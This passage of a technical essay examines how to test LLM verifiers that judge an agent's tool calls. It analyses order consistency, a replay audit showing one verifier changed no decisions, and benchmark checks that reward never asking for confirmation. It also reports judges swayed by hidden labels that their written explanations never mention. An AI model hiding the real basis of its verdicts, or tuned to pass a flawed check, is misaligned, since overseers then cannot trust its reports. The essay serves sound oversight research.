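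Part of the correlation between flips and errors is also arithmetic. With forced choices, a judge that flips on a pair is wrong in exactly one of the two orders. The error rate over both orders is therefore b + (1 − C) / 2, where b is the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders and C is the share judged the same way in both. A judge that flips more has more errors unless it is also wrong in both orders less often. Position bias and noise thus produce this correlation even if consistency is unrelated to the errors made in both orders.

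These correlations are reasonable evidence for preferring a much more consistent model when no labels are available, but weaker evidence for trusting a particular judge. The thirteen models range from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and general ability probably improves both consistency and accuracy across that range. The ranking is less certain between similar models. The correlations are also imprecise, since with thirteen models an approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from 0.4 to 0.9.

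Some individual rankings also look odd. Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both easy and hard questions. But GPT-5-Chat did best on another kind of consistency, how often a judge's separate scores favor the same answer as its direct comparison. On the easy questions, its scores and comparisons agreed 78% of the time, compared with 61% for Qwen3-4B. A developer choosing between these two models would therefore pick a different one depending on which kind of consistency they used.

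A rank correlation also can't show how often any judge is right. If all thirteen judges approved some type of harmful command, each would make more errors, but their ranking could stay the same. A developer deciding whether to let a verifier replace an actor's proposals needs to know the verifier's error rate on those proposals.

The relationship between consistency and correctness may weaken further once a developer tries to improve consistency directly. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers, which cut instability by 16% and ranking violations by 11%. They take this as evidence that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. That may well be why the rubrics helped, but a fixed rubric that rewarded long answers could also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

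*TrustJudge* (2025) traces violations of transitivity partly to ambiguous ties, and reduces these violations by using the judge's probabilities to combine its verdicts. It reports no loss of accuracy, which is the right thing to check after any change meant to improve consistency.

Feng and colleagues' objection to human labels is still reasonable. In Im's study, the two annotators initially agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy, and in 74% after they discussed the criteria. SAGE is also cheap, since the 19,500 verdicts in a full run can cost less than $7. It makes sense to run such a test first, discard verifiers whose verdicts often contradict each other, and then pay for human labels to check the ones that remain.

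### Counting only verdicts that are consistent and correct

If a developer wants a single figure, the share of pairs that the verifier gets right in both orders is better than consistency alone. This share is *a* in the notation above and 60% in the invented test. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls it "consistent accuracy".

A verifier that always picks the first slot has an order-averaged accuracy of 50% but a consistent accuracy of 0%. One that chooses at random has a consistent accuracy of 25%. One that always prefers the longer action is perfectly consistent, but its consistent accuracy is only the share of pairs in which the longer action is better.

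*PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to test five audio models as judges of speech. The models compared 5,175 pairs of recordings, for example to decide which speaker stressed a particular word, and could answer that the two were equally suitable. Ordinary accuracy, consistency and consistent accuracy all gave the same ranking of the five models, which supports Feng and colleagues' view. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked first on all three, was right only 62% of the time on average, while human listeners were right 79% of the time on a smaller sample.

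The rankings can also differ, as they do in Soumik's results on LLMBar. Each pair had one better answer and Soumik counted a tie as wrong, so judging in both orders and calling disagreements ties gives the consistent accuracy.

| Judge | Right in a single order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% |
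| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge in a single order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best when the verdicts in both orders had to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o scored almost the same in a single order but differed by about 8 points when both verdicts counted. Soumik concludes from the lower scores that swapping positions harms performance on such pairs. But requiring two correct verdicts instead of one can hardly raise a score, so the drop mainly shows how many correct verdicts depended on the order.

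Consistent accuracy is also limited, because it penalizes a flip and a consistent mistake equally. These three invented verifiers all have a consistent accuracy of 60%.

| Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips | Order consistency | Order-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 60% |

If a harness replaces an action only when the alternative wins in both orders, a bad action can replace a good one only if the verifier is wrong both times. The verifier in the first row would never cause a bad replacement on pairs like these, while the perfectly consistent one in the last row would cause the most. A developer should therefore report the share of pairs the verifier gets wrong in both orders alongside its consistent accuracy.

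### Which inferences hold

These inferences are valid for forced choices when one action in each pair is better:

- The verifier flips on 30% of pairs, so its order-averaged accuracy is at most 85%.
- The verdict changed when the order was reversed, so one of the two verdicts is wrong.
- The verifier prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so at least one of those preferences is wrong.
- The verifier sometimes flips and is right more than half the time on pairs like these, so its agreeing verdicts are right more often than its average verdict.

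These are not:

- The verifier never flips, so it is accurate.
- It gives the same verdict when the prompt is repeated, so it would also give that verdict in the other order.
- Each order is right 70% of the time, so a verdict that both orders support is right 84% of the time. This is true only if the errors are independent.
- A new prompt made the verifier more consistent, so it is now more accurate.
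- Consistent models tend to be better judges, so this consistent model can be trusted with these actions.
- Both orders prefer X, so X is safe to run.

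## Testing whether a verifier tells good actions from bad ones

A verifier is useful for replacing an actor's proposals only if it accepts good alternatives and rejects bad ones. Neither agreement between the two orders nor a rise in task success shows that it can do this. Dai and Huang's method, TwinCheck, requires agreement between the orders and raised an agent's success rate by 13 percentage points. But when they audited the result, they found that removing the verifier would have changed nothing.

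### How TwinCheck replaces an action

TwinCheck runs before the harness executes a tool call:

1. Three fixed rules look for a suspicious call. The first matches a call that would undo an earlier successful one, such as unlocking an account that the actor has just locked, when the user's latest message doesn't ask for it. The second matches a call that repeats a failed one with the same arguments. The third matches an outdated value, like the card ending 5561 in the card example. If no rule matches, the harness runs the actor's call.
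2. A program builds an alternative. It deletes a call that would undo earlier work, or replaces an outdated value with the current one. If the deletion leaves nothing to run and the earlier calls succeeded, the alternative is a fixed message saying that the operation is complete. A model writes the alternative only when no fixed edit applies.
3. The program checks the alternative's form, for example whether its arguments fit the tool's description.
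4. The verifier compares the actor's action with the alternative in both orders, within one request.
5. The program replaces the actor's action only if the verdicts in both orders meet four conditions.

In each order, the verifier names the better action, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, and says whether each action contains a fatal error. It also scores each action from 0 to 4 on five criteria, such as how well the action fits the user's goal. The program turns the scores for an action u into a quality:

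q(u) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(u) / 4 − 0.45 f(u)

Here sₖ(u) is the score on criterion k, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. The term f(u) is 1 if the verifier reports a fatal error and 0 otherwise. The program counts a negative quality value as 0.

The four conditions are:

- The verifier prefers the alternative.
- It finds a fatal error in the actor's action and none in the alternative.
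- Its confidence is at least 0.98.
- The alternative's quality is at least 0.50 higher.

Suppose the actor's action scores 3 on every criterion and the alternative scores 4. Their qualities are 0.75 and 1, so the margin of 0.25 is too small. If the verifier also finds a fatal error in the actor's action, its quality falls to 0.30 and the margin of 0.70 is large enough.

### Replaying the same run with and without replacements

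An actor samples its actions, so two runs of the same task can end differently even without a verifier. Dai and Huang control for this with *exact replay*. They ran the actor once on each task and stored its actions. To test TwinCheck, the harness repeats the stored actions until the program accepts a replacement, and the actor generates new actions only after that. TwinCheck can make one replacement per run. A run with no replacement must match the stored run exactly, so every difference in success comes from a run with a replacement.

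The tasks came from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In these tasks, a model answers a series of user messages by calling functions in simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account or a car. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the actor and the verifier.

On 159 tasks, TwinCheck raised the success rate from 45.3% to 58.5%, a gain of 13.2 points with a 95% interval from 8.2 to 18.8. It turned 21 failures into successes, which Dai and Huang call rescues, and no successes into failures, which they call harms.

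They then filled in one missing run and tested another 160 tasks, where success rose from 48.1% to 58.1% with 16 rescues and no harms. A script started this second batch only because the first had shown a gain and no harms, so the second batch isn't independent confirmation. Across all 320 tasks there were 37 rescues and no harms.

### Removing the verifier changed no decision

The audit covered every decision in those 320 runs.

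| What happened at the decision | Number |
|---|---|
| No rule matched the actor's call | 2,192 |
| The actor replied to the user or asked a question, which TwinCheck never revises | 1,119 |
| The run had already used its one replacement | 283 |
| The verifier judged an alternative | 71 |
| Total | 3,665 |

The verifier accepted all 71 alternatives. Dai and Huang confirmed that it had no effect on the decisions with a *fixed-candidate ablation*, which keeps the alternatives and the stored continuations and changes only the rule for accepting. When they removed the verifier and accepted every alternative, all 3,665 decisions stayed the same.

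All 37 rescues came from deleting the same function call, `releaseBrakePedal`, which is the unrequested brake release in the earlier example of a user who wants to check the fuel. Of the 71 alternatives, 70 deleted this call and the other replaced an outdated value.

The deletion helped because of how BFCL scores a run. BFCL's checker compares the state of the simulated services after each turn with the state that a reference solution produces (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026, *CAREFUL-Bench*). In these tasks the reference solution leaves the brake pedal down, so releasing it fails the turn. A one-line program that deleted unrequested brake releases would have produced all 37 rescues.

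The audit doesn't show that the verifier is useless, because it didn't test whether the verifier could reject harmful alternatives. All 71 alternatives appeared in runs that would have failed anyway, so none could turn a success into a failure. TwinCheck didn't change any of the 149 successful runs because its rules produced no alternatives in them. The absence of harm is therefore evidence about the rules rather than the verifier.

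The verifier's prompt also included the rule's reason for suspecting the call and the supporting evidence. A reason that describes the suspicious call can reveal which action was the actor's, even though the labels A and B didn't. The verifier may have accepted the deletion because the prompt already contained an argument for it.

Dai and Huang also tried using only the verifier's judgement of the forward order, and again no decision changed. But the verifier made that judgement in response to a prompt that contained both orders. To find out how a single-order verifier performs, a developer has to send new requests that each contain only one order.

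### Why the absolute verifier's lower score is not evidence for comparison

Dai and Huang compared TwinCheck with two other policies on 160 tasks. In one, a model revised the suspicious action directly. In the other, an absolute verifier judged it.

| Policy | Success rate | Replacements | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 45.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct revision | 46.2% | 9 | 2 | 0 |
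| Absolute verifier | 46.9% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| TwinCheck | 58.1% | 39 | 21 | 0 |

Comparison does not explain TwinCheck's 11-point advantage over the absolute verifier, because the audit showed that TwinCheck would also have scored 58.1% without any comparison.

The policies differed in the alternatives they considered. All three used the same rules to decide when to consider a replacement, but the absolute verifier never saw TwinCheck's deletion of the brake call. It scored the actor's action alone and combined the quality q with its confidence c into a "health" value:

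h = (2q − 1)c

If the original action's health was below 0.60, a model wrote a repair based on the verifier's diagnosis. The program accepted the repair only if its health was at least 0.60 and at least 0.02 higher than the original's. The success rates therefore don't show whether the brake release passed the absolute verifier's check, or failed it and the model wrote no acceptable repair.

TwinCheck's 71 would have been uninformative even if both verifiers had judged the same alternatives, as a fair test requires. When no alternative can do harm, no verifier can beat a program that accepts everything, because rejecting an alternative can only lose a rescue.

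### A pool with good and bad alternatives

In an exploratory study, Dai and Huang built a pool in which accepting everything was sometimes a mistake. They used 361 tasks, nearly all of those they had used while developing TwinCheck. A model looked at up to eight of the actor's decisions per task and proposed repairs based on the user's request and the actor's earlier actions. They kept the first well-formed repair for each task, which gave 195 alternatives from 1,983 attempts.

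The verifier judged each alternative in both orders. The harness then executed the alternative regardless of the verdict, and the actor continued from there, so the pool includes outcomes even for alternatives that the verifier rejected. Any acceptance rule can then be tested on the same stored results, using the original run if the rule rejects the alternative and the continuation if it accepts.

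Of the 195 alternatives, 16 turned a failure into a success, 10 turned a success into a failure and 169 made no difference to the outcome. Dai and Huang tried several acceptance rules, revising them after studying the failures. The table shows three of these rules, from earliest to last.

| Rule | Accepted, of 195 | Helpful accepted, of 16 | Harmful accepted, of 10 | Tasks completed, of 361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
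| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 174 |
| Accept everything | 195 | 16 | 10 | 180 |
| Conservative obligations | 36 | 7 | 0 | 181 |
| Relative preservation | 71 | 8 | 0 | 182 |
| Local correction | 83 | 9 | 0 | 183 |

The last rule rejected all 10 harmful alternatives, but with so few, the exact 95% interval for its acceptance rate runs from 0% to 31%. The upper limit is 31% because a verifier that accepted harmful alternatives at that rate would still have about a 2.5% chance of rejecting ten in a row. For helpful alternatives, 9 of 16 gives an interval from 30% to 80%.

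The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails here. For 0 of 10 it has zero width, which would imply certainty that the verifier never accepts a harmful action. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval does well on yes-or-no results. For 0 of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

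There is still some evidence that the verifier could tell helpful alternatives from harmful ones. The revised rule accepted 9 of the 26 alternatives and none of the 10 harmful ones. A rule that accepted 9 at random would avoid all the harmful ones about once in 270 tries. This overstates the evidence, because Dai and Huang had revised the rule using these same tasks. Their first rule accepted 7 helpful alternatives and no harmful ones, which would happen by chance about once in 57 tries.

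Telling good actions from bad ones did not lead to many more completed tasks. Compared with accepting everything, the last rule prevented 10 harms but gave up 7 rescues, a net gain of 3 tasks in 361. If prevented harms and lost rescues were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 would happen 63% of the time. The verifier is more valuable if a harm is worse than a missed rescue, for example when the harm is a payment that the shop can't reverse.

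### One continuation is a weak label

Each "helpful" or "harmful" label in this pool depends on a single continuation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that changing one step also makes the agent resample all its later decisions. An alternative that does nothing can therefore seem to rescue or ruin a run.

Even if none of the 195 alternatives had any effect, about 25 would seem to help or hurt if each run had a 7% chance of ending differently from usual (195 × 2 × 0.07 × 0.93). The actual number was 26. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a verifier could not predict purely random labels, but it may account for some of the 16 helpful alternatives and some of the 10 harmful ones.

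In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compare a replacement action with the agent's original action by running the agent several times after each. They restore a simulated online retailer's back office to its state before a chosen step and check that every earlier observation matches byte for byte. The harness then executes the replacement, and the agent continues from there five times. The harness also re-executes the original action at the same step, followed by five new continuations. The replacement's score is the difference between the two success rates.

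Preparation for the experiment showed how unreliable a single run can be. The researchers took 65 recorded successes, replayed the agent's own action at an early step, and continued each run five times from there. Only 41 succeeded again in at least four of the five continuations. The agents were deliberately small models, so a stronger agent may be more stable.

Running five continuations on each side instead of one makes a false label much less likely. If an alternative has no effect and every continuation has an even chance of success, the outcomes differ half the time with one continuation on each side, but with five, the success counts differ by four or more only 2% of the time.

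### When the prompt gives away the answer

Dai and Huang also reran the actor on the 320 tasks of the main test, using a broader method of proposing repairs. This gave 76 alternatives, of which 35 were helpful and 2 harmful. The actor completed 147 tasks alone, 163 with the verifier's first set of judgements, and 180 when every alternative was accepted.

An audit then found that labels describing how the program built each alternative had leaked into the verifier's prompts. The verifier could have mistaken these labels for constraints set by the user, so Dai and Huang removed them and had the verifier judge every pair again.

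In the new judgements, the verifier accepted only 3 of the 76 alternatives. It rejected all 35 helpful ones and accepted one of the two harmful ones, which left 146 completed tasks, one fewer than with no verifier. Rejecting 35 of 35 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 10% for helpful alternatives.

In the neutral test, all 35 helpful alternatives again concerned the brake release, and the verifier rejected every one. In the main test, it had accepted every alternative that deleted this call. This may be because its verdicts in the main test followed the rule's stated reason. But the two tests also used different proposals, prompts and acceptance rules, so the contrast is only suggestive.

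The effect of the leaked labels within the second test is also uncertain. Dai and Huang removed the labels and collected new judgements at the same time, so the change could come from the labels, from randomness in the verifier's replies or from both. To separate them, a developer would send the original prompts several more times, then the label-free prompts the same number of times. If the repeated original prompts still produced many acceptances, randomness would not explain the difference.

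The verifier's explanations are unlikely to reveal a leak of this kind. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added false labels such as "human", "LLM" or "expert" to answers and found that they changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini, although the written explanations never mentioned them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found much the same for more models, which favored answers labeled as human-written or recent and almost never gave the label as a reason. Labels such as "actor's proposal" and "suggested correction" could similarly affect a verifier that checks actions.

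### When the outcome check is wrong

The neutral verifier may have been right to reject the brake deletions. A user who asks an agent to start the car and check the fuel has not said where the brake pedal should end up, and Dai and Huang acknowledge that releasing it may be consistent with that request. The deletions counted as "helpful" because they matched the benchmark's reference state.

Two other cases from the exploratory work show how a check can credit or blame the wrong thing. In one, a repair changed 750 miles to 750 kilometers, as the tool's documentation required. The run then succeeded, but only because the actor happened to treat the brake differently later. In the other, a repair replaced an insurance purchase with a question, because the user's request left unclear whether an amount was the premium or the coverage. The checker recorded a harm, although asking was arguably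 the better decision.

BFCL penalizes agents for asking questions, because its simulated user follows a script and never answers. If the agent asks for confirmation instead of acting, it fails the turn whenever the reference solution calls a function. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the reference takes a destructive action, such as deleting a file or placing an order, in 322 of the 734 turns in the basic category, and none of those 322 turns includes a confirmation. A verifier that prefers to ask before deleting will therefore look worse on this benchmark than one that never asks.

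In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions. Its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but it was no better at distinguishing requests that gave enough information from requests that didn't. They also found 31 BFCL items with errors in the reference solution or the task.

Outcome checks can also miss harm. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) took correct runs from two benchmarks and added changes that nobody had requested. In one AppWorld task, the agent asks coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. The benchmark's tests still passed the run when the agent sent one coworker the same payment request twice. If a verifier blocked the second request, the test result would not improve. Counting the new requests fixed the problem without failing any correct runs.

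Errors of this kind aren't rare. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 agent runs from four families of benchmarks, including BFCL. The experts disagreed with the official result in 92 runs (18.5%). If a developer's labels were wrong that often in two equal groups of helpful and harmful alternatives, a perfect verifier would seem to accept 81.5% of the helpful ones and 18.5% of the harmful ones.

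*Veritas* (2026) found that outcome checks written by a model err mainly by rejecting correct work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), most of the wrong rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Such a check would record a failure whether or not the harness replaced the actor's action, so no alternative would seem to make a difference. A developer can catch such checks by running each one on at least one known success and one known failure.

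### A test procedure

A developer can combine these lessons into one test:

1. Choose tasks that played no part in writing the rules or prompts, and keep all versions of a scenario together.
2. Save states from the actor's runs, including successful ones, and collect alternatives that should help and alternatives that should hurt.
3. Remove anything from the prompts that reveals where an action came from. If the verifier will receive a rule's reason in normal use, test it with and without that reason.
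4. Have every verifier judge the same pairs before execution, using only the information it would have at that point. Include a pairwise verifier with each order in a separate request, a pairwise verifier with one random order, and an absolute verifier that scores both actions in separate calls.
5. Execute every alternative whatever the verdicts, with several continuations for both the alternative and the actor's original action.
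6. Sort the alternatives into helpful, harmful and neutral, and have a person review a sample of these labels.
7. For each verifier, report the share of helpful alternatives it accepts and the share of harmful ones separately. Also report how many tasks the agent would complete, next to the results of accepting everything and rejecting everything.

Keeping versions of a scenario together matters on BFCL because its four multi-turn categories are variations on the same 200 scenarios, as Liu and Han explain. A rule that works on the version used in development will often work on the others too. Dai and Huang used 401 of the 800 tasks during development and tested on others. If they had picked those 401 at random, nearly nine in ten of the test tasks would have shared a scenario with a development task.

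A test should show the verifier only what it would see in use, because judging a finished run is a different skill from judging one in progress. Canale and Soulis tested models on diagnosing failed runs afterwards and on intervening while a run was under way. In the live test, they mixed in runs that were going to succeed, without telling the models which ones. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but the weakest of the five models they tested at live intervention.

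Separate acceptance rates for good and bad actions matter because a verifier that can't tell them apart can still have high overall accuracy. Of the 76 alternatives in Dai and Huang's pool, 37 changed the outcome, and a verifier that accepted everything would have been right on 35 of those 37, or 95%. In a pool of mostly harmful alternatives, a verifier that rejected everything would look just as good. A developer also needs both rates to weigh recoveries against disruptions, as Vasudev and colleagues' inequality requires.

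### How many alternatives a test needs

The number of harmful alternatives usually limits what a test can establish. The table shows the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate at which a verifier accepts harmful alternatives, when it accepted none in the test.

| Harmful alternatives, none accepted | Highest plausible acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 36 | 10% |
| 72 | 5% |
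| 368 | 1% |

Only 10 of the 195 alternatives in Dai and Huang's mixed pool were harmful. At that rate, a developer who waited for harmful alternatives to occur would need about 1,400 alternatives from 2,600 tasks to collect 72 of them. That is more than three times as many tasks as BFCL's multi-turn categories contain.

Comparing two verifiers takes even more data, because only the alternatives they disagree on help to show which is better. Suppose a pairwise and an absolute verifier disagree on 20% of the helpful and harmful alternatives, and the pairwise one is right in two thirds of the disagreements. A test needs about 70 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which requires about 350 helpful or harmful alternatives. In the mixed pool, 26 of 195 alternatives changed the outcome. At that rate, finding 350 would take about 2,600 alternatives.

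An easier method is to create harmful alternatives by changing one action in a successful run so that the task fails, for example by charging the wrong card, repeating a payment or skipping a required step. Abrich tested outcome checks with such edits and confirmed each edit's effect by inspecting the stored data. He cautions that hand-written edits are not a sample of the mistakes agents naturally make. Planted errors may be easier for a verifier to detect, so developers should report results for planted and natural errors separately.
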